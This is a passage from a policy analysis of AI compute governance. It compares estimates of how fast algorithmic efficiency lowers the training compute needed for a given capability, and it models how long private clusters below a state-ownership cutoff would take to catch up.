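Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Measuring k requires groups of models that differ only in size, and the estimate uses three: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the models most capable at release, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

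That figure depends heavily on k. If b rises by 0.3 a year, the required computing falls by a factor of 4.5 a year using Llama 2's k (0.20) and 12 using Llama 3.1's (0.12). The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much and had no strong reason to leave it out. Across the three families, the researchers' range is 1× to 50× a year.

The 6× estimate follows the most capable models, so it is closer to the gain at the frontier. A second estimate follows the models with the highest b at each date, which got the most capability out of their compute. It is closer to the catch-up rate and is higher, at about 9× a year with a range of 3× to 40×. Both estimates exclude distilled models, although developers often do not disclose whether a model is distilled. Including distilled models and a family of Alibaba's Qwen models lowered the 6× estimate only to about 5×.

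Other analyses of the same data gave different rates. Estimating k from every model with a known training compute, instead of from the three families, lowered the rates to 2.7× for the most capable models and 3.5× for the most efficient ones. These are probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this calculation attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute. A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20×, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×, but it also has difficulty separating the two causes. Epoch AI lists another statistical estimate, by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, of 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

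### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher measured the catch-up rate more directly in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released between 2023 and 2025. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index was then an average of ten benchmarks.

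He set thresholds at index scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on. For each threshold, he selected every model that had reached the score with less training compute than any model before it. He plotted their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitted a straight line. The line's slope is the catch-up rate at that threshold.

Twelve thresholds had enough models to fit a line. Seven of the lines gave rates between 8.6× and 26× a year, and the median of all twelve was 16×, so the compute needed halved about every three months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of the slopes, using weights he chose himself, and got 57× a year. The two figures differ mainly because of the threshold at 45, where the required compute fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year. Without it, his weighted mean would be about 25×. He gave no weight to the three highest thresholds, which had only two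 models each and rates of 2.1×, 11× and 5.7×.

As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 and scored higher. That elevenfold saving is equivalent to roughly 46× a year. However, Scher chose models that were each near the best in compute efficiency when they came out, so the pair is not a random sample.

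*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar calculation in an appendix, with a median of about 10× a year and results from 2× to 400× depending on the capability level. Ho and colleagues considered it less reliable than their main estimate because each line had so few models. Scher replied that the main estimate rests on just twelve Llama models. He also saw no reason to exclude distilled models, since developers will use existing models to train new ones.

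Scher is right about distillation for setting a cutoff, because an operator below the cutoff may use any model it can access. But the rate he measured depends on that access, and a state that owned the largest clusters could refuse to release the models it trained there. Private operators would then have to catch up without distilling those models, and would probably do so more slowly.

### Objections to the higher rates

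A commenter on Scher's analysis argued that the high rates were due to two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. He said their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model would look efficient beside them. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter accepted that he had been wrong about the main cause, but he noted that the drop in the mean was large for the removal of two models, and he suspected that Grok 3 alone accounted for it.

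Measuring progress at a single threshold can greatly overstate how fast the required computing is falling. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, but that tenfold improvement was not developed in a week. Ho and colleagues give a similar example in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with around a fifth of the compute. Carelessly annualizing that difference would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million, times a year.

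A government should still take such gaps seriously. If it had set a cutoff just low enough to cover a run like Grok 3's, a facility well below the cutoff could have trained an equivalent model almost at once. But the government should not project the first week's drop into later years, because it happens only once. After the wasteful model is no longer the standard, the compute needed falls at the ordinary rate.

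The critic also thought that the spread of results discredited the method. The slowest line fell by only 1.15× a year, in a version restricted to the most reliable compute estimates, and the fastest fell by more than 10^16× a year, in a version that included uncertain ones. Scher answered that the spread makes any single number doubtful, but that most of the lines still fell faster than the 3× a year he used to believe. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catching up.

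Small errors in the compute estimates make the problem worse. The method selects the model with the lowest estimated training compute at each level, so a single estimate that is too low can determine the whole line, while one that is too high is usually excluded. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200× because of mistaken entries for two models. Missing models also distort the lines. GPT-4 is the first model in his data to pass levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models with unknown training compute had probably passed the lowest of these earlier. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and perhaps with less compute, but it is absent from the data because it has no good compute estimate.

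An earlier Epoch AI paper on programs that classify images, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, also found that estimates of this kind could differ by about a factor of ten depending on the threshold. Progress looks faster when the threshold is harder, because early models would have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach it, while they could reach an easy one with only a little extra compute.

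Developers may also tune newer models to the benchmarks or train them on text that contains the answers, which would make both methods overstate progress. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one large developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, compared with a normal rise of 0.55 units a year at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the test used only 19 benchmarks, and a published score is a crude sign of tuning. Scher's index is also biased towards new models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that few developers trained their models for in 2023.

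Reasoning models raise a different problem because they shift some of the computing from training to use. In the comparison of Qwen models, the newer one wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index and the older one about 8.5 million. Scher estimated that this cost roughly $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one, even though the newer model had taken far less compute to train. He regards this as a minor concern because a single dangerous task costs little either way, and he cites a study in which AI models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. The critic replied that the running cost does matter for ordinary economic uses.

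Scher has the better argument when a single success, such as breaking into a particular system, is enough to cause harm. A private operator would then willingly use ten times as much computing per answer to avoid needing a larger training cluster. If the danger comes from running thousands of copies of a model for months, the extra computing needed to run them is a real obstacle, and a small cluster might be able to train the model but not run it at that scale.

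### A forecast that nobody can score

Scher and the critic both made numerical forecasts of the least compute a model would need to score 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025. It had scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the least compute of any known model at that level.

The critic forecast about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. That is a reduction of about 13× in a year, with a range of 3.8× to 63×. Scher forecast 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a reduction of 20×, with an interval of 2× to 200×. After a long argument, their forecasts were close, although the critic added that index scores would probably overstate the kind of progress he had in mind.

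The date has passed, but a score of 65 no longer means what it did. Version 4.0 of the index dropped three of the original ten benchmarks, on general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition programming, because the best models had nearly mastered them. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes their replacements, which include unpublished physics problems on which several models failed completely. The Decoder reported when version 4.0 came out that the highest score had fallen to 50, from 73 on the previous version.

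Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests again on 16 June, when it upgraded three evaluations, removed one and reweighted the rest. On 6 August it gave the top score as 63, for Claude Opus 5, so no model of any size had reached 65 on that version of the index less than eight weeks before the forecast fell due. Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.2 on 4 September, and the index has since reached version 5.0.1. None of the nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, is unchanged from the original ten. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed as well as because the models did.

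The forecast therefore cannot be scored from the published index. Someone could still settle it by running the ten original benchmarks on the efficient small models of 2026 and estimating each model's training compute. It would be easier to score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the new index and look for models that match it with less training compute, but that would not test the original forecast, because the new tests measure different skills. A law that tied its cutoff to a commercial index would have the same problem whenever the company revised its tests.

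### A working range

In February 2026, Anson Ho, who led both statistical studies, estimated for Epoch AI that progress was around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute, including post-training. He stressed that this was a guess and that he might give a different number on another day. No published estimate fully captures improvements in post-training, because developers disclose too little about the compute they spend on it.

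Simpler comparisons tend to give lower figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge. Ho converts this into a gain of 2× to 5× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of around 3× a year based on the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Prices reflect the efficiency of running a model, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

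For the next year or two, a government could reasonably use a catch-up rate of about 10× a year as its central assumption, with 3× as a slow case and 20× as a fast one. The slow case matches what researchers found for pre-training before distillation and reasoning models became common. Rates much above 20× depend on a few steep lines and on weights that Scher chose by hand. Extending even 10× over a long period would be risky. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it would imply a nearly million-fold reduction in required computing, which Ho himself finds hard to believe.

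| Estimate | Models covered | What it measures | Yearly rate | Interval or range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Compute for a given loss, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%); 1.5–64× with later data | Treats all laboratories in a year as equally efficient |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | Up to 2025 | Compute for a given capability, closer to the frontier gain | 6× | 1–50× across model families | Depends on twelve Llama models |
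| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most efficient models | Up to 2025 | Compute for a given capability, closer to the catch-up rate | 9× | 3–40× across model families | Same, and leaves out distilled models |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, regression | Up to 2025 | Effect of release date after allowing for compute | 20× | 7–40× (95%) | Compute and methods improved together |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | Up to 2025 | Catch-up rate | 10× (median) | 2–400× across capability levels | Very few models on each line |
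| Scher for MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | Catch-up rate | 16× | 2.1× to about 30,000× across thresholds | Sensitive to single models and to errors in compute estimates |
| Scher for MIRI, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | Catch-up rate | 57× | Same lines as the median | One threshold raises it from about 25× |
| Scher for MIRI, overall view | Forecast for the following year | Catch-up rate | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | Personal judgement; changes to the index prevent scoring |
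| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Recent models | Progress including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | Personal judgement; little public data on post-training |

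## How long a smaller cluster takes to catch up

Suppose the state owns every cluster above a cutoff, and one of them trains a model with a capability that no other model has. A private cluster below the cutoff has a tenth of that cluster's capacity. How soon its operator can train an equally capable model depends on the gap in capacity and on how fast the computing needed to train such a model falls.

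### The catch-up formula

Let C be the training compute of the large cluster's model, and assume that nobody could have reached the capability with less at the time. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, where g is the catch-up rate, then after t years

required compute = C / g^t

A cluster with 1/K of the capacity, running equally long at the same utilisation, delivers C/K. That is enough once g^t = K, so

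t = ln K / ln g

The table applies this to rates from the two previous sections. The lowest rate comes from experiments on small models. The rates of 3×, 10× and 20× are the slow, central and fast cases of the working range, and 57× is Scher's weighted mean.

| Catch-up rate g, per year | Catch-up time for K = 10 | Catch-up time for K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
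| 10× | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 20× | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 57× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

A hundredfold gap lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one, because the time depends on the logarithm of K. A state that lowered its cutoff to a tenth would gain one year if algorithmic efficiency improved 10× a year, or about two years if it improved 3× a year, but it would have many more sites to own or license.

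### Longer training runs

A private operator can also let its cluster run for longer. If it runs m times as long as the large cluster did, it can start after

t = ln(K/m) / ln g

Doubling the length of the run lets the operator start about 7.6 months earlier at a catch-up rate of 3×, 3.6 months earlier at 10× and 2.1 months earlier at 57×. If the large cluster trained for 90 days, doubling also adds three months to the run. Compared with waiting for improved methods, the operator therefore finishes more than four months sooner at 3×, about three weeks sooner at 10× and nearly a month later at 57×.

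A run of 1/ln g years finishes earliest, whatever the size of the gap. That is about 11 months at 3×, five months at 10× and three months at 57×. At 3×, an operator with a tenth of the capacity would finish 1.6 years behind the large cluster with the best run length, instead of 2.1 years with a 90-day run. At 10×, the best run length would save only three weeks. A 900-day run would make up for a tenfold gap without better methods, but at 10× it would end more than a year after a 90-day run that started later to use better methods. These figures assume that the operator keeps the same methods throughout a run. Switching to better data partway could make long runs somewhat more attractive.

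### Why one rate is not enough

The formula uses the same g for every capability, but some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. In an example Epoch AI takes from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, replacing an LSTM with a transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute of a rival still using LSTMs would have remained behind after switching to transformers at the smaller scale, but moved ahead at the larger one.

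If the efficiency gain f(C) depends on training compute C, the smaller cluster catches up when the gain at the large cluster's training compute reaches K. The rate of 1.57× a year comes from models trained with at most 10^19 FLOP, whereas a cutoff is meant for runs of perhaps 10^26. If new methods save more compute at that scale, a tenfold gap would close in less than five years. It could also take longer, because strict data selection helped the small models a great deal but helps large ones less.

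Progress is also uneven. If a new architecture closed a tenfold gap within months, a government relying on the average rate over the previous five years would have no warning.

### DeepSeek-V3's cluster

The best-documented case of a small cluster competing with much larger ones is from December 2024, when DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips (DeepSeek, 2024). According to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the H800 resembles the H100 but, to comply with regulations, has slower links between chips and less capacity for very precise arithmetic.

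SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the H800 matches it, the cluster had a peak of 2.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about a fiftieth of the 2023 order's cutoff. But DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers. The peak for those is twice as high, which puts the cluster at about a twenty-fifth of the cutoff. The University of Tübingen's *H100* lists a figure twice as high again for "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. By that figure, the cluster is a twelfth of the cutoff. A law that refers to a theoretical maximum must therefore specify the number format and whether sparsity counts, or owners could dispute a cluster's capacity by a factor of four.

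The main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on this cluster. At Zhao and colleagues' figure of about 250 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per token, the run used 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 39% of what the chips could have done in that time at their 16-bit peak.

Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates that model's performance as comparable to or worse than DeepSeek-V3's, although Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times DeepSeek's 2.788 million. With K = 11 and g = 10 in the formula, the predicted catch-up time is just over a year, more than twice the five months DeepSeek took.

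Much of the difference comes from Meta's design choice. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model that needs about 2,450 billion operations per token, almost ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Mixture-of-experts designs already existed, so Meta probably used more compute than it needed to reach this level, whereas the formula assumes it used the minimum. A state laboratory that chose cautious, familiar designs would likewise have a shorter lead than its chip count suggested.

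DeepSeek's engineers also adapted the model to their hardware. The H800's links inside each eight-chip machine ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, so the engineers avoided a common way of splitting calculations between chips and sent each token to experts on at most four machines. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. An operator held below a cutoff would have the same reason to find designs that suit a small cluster.

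However, the comparison makes catching up look easier than it was. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, which included tests of 8-bit training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so an operator with only 2,048 chips would have needed far longer than 54 days to do both the experiments and the final training run. A cutoff for single facilities would not stop the operator from running the experiments elsewhere, since separate experiments don't need a fast connection to each other.

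Benchmark scores may also have exaggerated how close DeepSeek came. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model built on V3, for economically valuable work. The paper says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, Chinese models from summer 2026, can do many of the same coding tasks as the models that made Anthropic's revenue rise sharply.

### Later models with known training compute

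Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Readers can use these figures to compare the formula with newer models.

| Earlier model | Compute (FLOP) and score | Later model | Compute (FLOP) and score | K | Time between releases | Formula at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25; 142.0 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10^24; 142.2 | 8 | 3 months | 11 months |
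| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26; 147.4 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24; 148.2 | 86 | 7 months | 23 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25; 150.0 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24; 148.2 | 11 | 6 months, not quite level | 13 months |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed GPT-5 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, a little over eight months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI lists no training compute for Kimi K2.6, so it cannot be used to complete the last comparison.

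The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are labelled speculative. If they are roughly right, and each developer trained for 90 days at 40% utilisation, Grok 4 needed a cluster of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, well above the 2023 cutoff. GPT-5, the more capable model, needed only a fifth of the cutoff. Kimi K2.5 needed less than a fiftieth of the cutoff, about the capacity of DeepSeek-V3's cluster. A state that owned only the sites above the cutoff would have owned Grok 4's cluster but not GPT-5's. Within seven months, a very small private cluster could have trained a model that matched Grok 4.

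These pairs are a biased sample because each compares an efficient model with an earlier one that it nearly matched or beat. Grok 4 was also probably inefficient for its size. The three later models all have open weights, so anyone can download them. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private benchmarks whose questions are secret. Doubling the times in the table brings the GPT-5 comparison close to the formula's prediction, but the other comparisons still show a faster catch-up than it predicts. At the central rate of 10×, a government should expect a tenfold lead to last about a year, but allow for the possibility that it lasts only six months.

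### The lag of open-weight models

The lag between open-weight and closed models may be only an indirect measure of how long a smaller cluster takes to catch up. Epoch AI at first put the average lag at three months on its index. In May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points, for the period since January. The lag differs between skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

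In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in offensive computer skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

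AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

None of these lags measures how long a cluster below the threshold would take to catch up, because whether a developer publishes its weights is a poor guide to the size of its cluster. OpenAI, one of the largest users of computing, released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. Developers of open models are also scaling up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), from a personal newsletter, reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4.

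Growth of this kind shortens the lag without any help from better methods. If a follower increases its computing by a factor of s each year, its catch-up time becomes

t = ln K / (ln g + ln s)

At g = 10, a follower closes a tenfold gap in twelve months if its computing stays constant, and in eight if its computing triples every year. A binding cutoff would stop private operators' computing from growing (s = 1), so they would take longer to catch up than today's open-weight developers do from the same starting gap. Open-weight developers can also learn from closed models' answers, which a state might withhold. Both differences suggest an enforced cutoff would give the state a lead of more than four months, if the gap in computing was at least as large as today's.

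Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Putting K = 10 and t = 4 months into the formula would give a catch-up rate of 1,000× a year, which is implausibly high. Company spending covers experiments and serving customers as well as training, and open-weight developers had the two advantages just described.

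### Learning from a stronger model

An operator can distil a stronger model by collecting that model's answers to many questions, often with the reasoning behind them, and training its own model on them. Learning from these worked solutions reduces the trial and error its model needs. Reproducing DeepSeek-R1's skills this way takes about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI, whereas DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion to train V3. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on its Claude models' answers, and MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens.

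How much compute distillation saves depends on how broad a capability the operator wants. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the compute needed for a given score fell several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and by several orders of magnitude on a test of mathematics. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed across many skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Smaller distilled models lose more of the original model's ability. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A distilled model may also do well on the benchmarks its developer targeted but worse elsewhere. Epoch AI expects developers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning across many kinds of task.

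If distillation divides the compute a follower needs by d, a state that withholds its models' answers delays the follower by

ln d / ln g years

Here g must be the rate without distillation. If "several-fold" means three to five times, the delay is 12 to 18 months at 3× a year and six to eight months at 10×. The shorter delay seems more likely because Ho and colleagues' rate of about 9× a year excludes models known to be distilled, though undisclosed distillation may have raised that rate.

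The delay would apply only to capabilities that the state's models reached first. Private operators could still learn from every model already released and from each other's new ones. They could also copy the state's methods if these became known. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI showed with o1 that reasoning models worked, several rivals built their own within months, in some cases with several times less training compute.

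Secrecy would also deny most of the public direct use of the clusters it had paid for. If the state offered its best models to everyone over the internet, customers could save the answers and train their own models on them. The state could check customers' identities and limit how much each one used, but a group with many accounts could still gather a few billion tokens. To prevent this distillation reliably, it would have to restrict its models to a small number of trusted users. Even then, someone who stole a copy of the weights would not need to train the model at all.

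### The access effect and the performance effect

A private operator that matches last year's frontier model may still be behind the state. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a developer with a given budget can reach a higher level than before.

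Their model includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms, so it also covers the growing number of operators who can afford a cluster just below the cutoff. They cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The catch-up formula describes the part of the access effect that comes from better methods. DeepSeek's models illustrate the performance effect. The May 2025 version of R1 took about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released six months later, took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 146.5.

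Pilz and colleagues argue that large developers will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, because better methods that let a smaller developer reach some capability X have typically taken the largest developer beyond it. In their example, the largest developer reaches X first, a company with a moderate budget later, and an individual later still. They conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

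The delay before smaller sites catch up is a good argument for controlling the largest ones. The state would learn of a new danger at a site it controlled and could use the delay to prepare, for instance by having the model find software flaws so that engineers could fix them. Private operators would still reach each capability eventually, but the delay would grow if the state kept expanding its clusters while the cutoff held private ones at a fixed size. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, a state that started with a tenfold advantage and tripled its capacity every year would extend its lead from one year to almost two and a half years after three years.

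The argument assumes that everyone has equally good methods. If private researchers needed only a fifth as much compute as state researchers for the same result, the state's tenfold advantage in capacity would shrink to twofold, and the lead would last under four months if efficiency improved 10× a year. A state laboratory would have to hire from companies that pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic. But large clusters make it easier to test whether a new method works at scale, and the leading companies' money and compute attract researchers. Epoch AI thinks efficiency alone is unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. That conclusion would apply to a state laboratory only if it recruited as well as the companies do.

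Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large cluster. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, and that such specialised biological models could help someone design a weapon. The owner of a large cluster may also miss a dangerous capability unless it looks for it.

How much the state's lead helps depends on the kind of harm. In computer security, a stronger model can help defenders repair systems before weaker models can attack them, so staying a year ahead is useful for as long as the lead lasts. But a stronger biological model may not be able to find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one designed. Once private operators can train the weaker model, a stronger one gives the state little protection. Against that kind of danger, the cutoff provides only the catch-up time to prepare other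 defences, such as checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

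## Fixed cutoffs

A fixed cutoff stays the same until lawmakers change it. Suppose a law adopted the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold from Executive Order 14110, dropped the order's provision for updates, and required the state to own every site above that capacity. As algorithms improved, private operators below the cutoff would gradually become able to train models that had once needed a larger site. As companies built bigger clusters, the state would also have to take over more sites, including many that posed no special danger.

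A better number does not correct both errors, as AI policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Because computing gets cheaper, a government has to raise its threshold over time to avoid burdening start-ups. But developers also learn to use computing more efficiently, so a higher threshold misses more of the capable models. Ball's example is GPT-4, which he puts at 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

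### Capabilities that fall below the cutoff

Reaching a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 101,000 H100 chips. Suppose training a model with a given capability takes all of these chips 90 days when the law takes effect. Dividing the number of chips by g^t, as in the catch-up formula, gives the number that could later train an equally capable model in 90 days.

| Time since the law took effect | Chips needed at 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 20× a year |
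|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 101,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| One year | 34,000 | 10,000 | 5,100 |
| Two years | 11,000 | 1,000 | 250 |

The largest legal private cluster reaches the same capability much sooner than one would expect from the table. It is almost as big as the site the state took, so a small improvement in algorithmic efficiency makes up the difference. A fixed cutoff delays private operators for a useful time only if a capability initially requires far more computing than the cutoff allows.

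Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes, from the progress of open models that run on a personal computer, that new frontier capabilities will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based regulation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes using compute thresholds to trigger a pause in AI development, accepts the problem and recommends giving regulators the power to revise the thresholds quickly.

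Lawmakers could set a lower initial cutoff to allow for later improvements. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that work done after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% of the pre-training compute. They suggest that regulators could leave a margin of about tenfold for future techniques like these. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, which includes gains from post-training, that margin would last one year.

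### Sites that rise above the cutoff

The best available forecast of the second error concerns models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many released models will have used more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act, or more than 10^26. They assumed that AI compute would grow about 4.1× a year, with 40% going to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the next two years. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes roughly as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute.

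They also counted the models that a relative threshold would cover if it applied to any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
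| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The two fixed thresholds cover more models every year, while the relative one covers about 15 new models a year. The contrast looks larger in the table than it is, because the columns for the fixed thresholds are running totals and the column for the relative one counts only new models. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives about 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. A regulator's workload would therefore double in two years under the 10^26 FLOP threshold and hardly change under the relative one.

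When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within the 90% interval. This supports the forecast less than it seems to, because they had used data from those same years to choose their assumptions. Their medians are also somewhat low because their database leaves out many less prominent models.

Kumar and Manning report that in April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. That count is now 18 months old, so a newer one is needed to check the forecast against models released since. The forecast may be too high for the largest runs. Its median estimate is two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, with an interval from zero to five. Josh You of Epoch AI expected no pre-training run of that size until 2027, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

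A state that owns sites needs to know how many there are, and that number could be higher or lower than the number of models. One cluster can train several models a year, and a cluster below the 2023 cutoff can train a model above 10^26 FLOP. Many large sites train no models. Heim and Koessler point out that a threshold on capacity applies to infrastructure that can run models as well as train them. Kumar and Manning assume that 60% to 70% of AI computing goes to experiments, answering users' requests and other work besides training released models. A cutoff based on capacity alone would require the state to take over data centres that mostly serve customers.

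The stock of chips gives a rough ceiling on how fast the number of sites could grow. In one of the projections Kumar and Manning use, the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.25× a year, from 1.35× as many chips and 1.65× the performance per chip. If companies used all the new capacity to build sites just above the cutoff, there would be about 11 times as many after three years. In practice they put much of it into fewer, larger sites. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that xAI's Colossus in Memphis was thought to be the only single site large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP. By You's estimate, such a run would take at least 200,000 chips, about twice as many H100s as the 2023 cutoff allows.

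### The choice of unit

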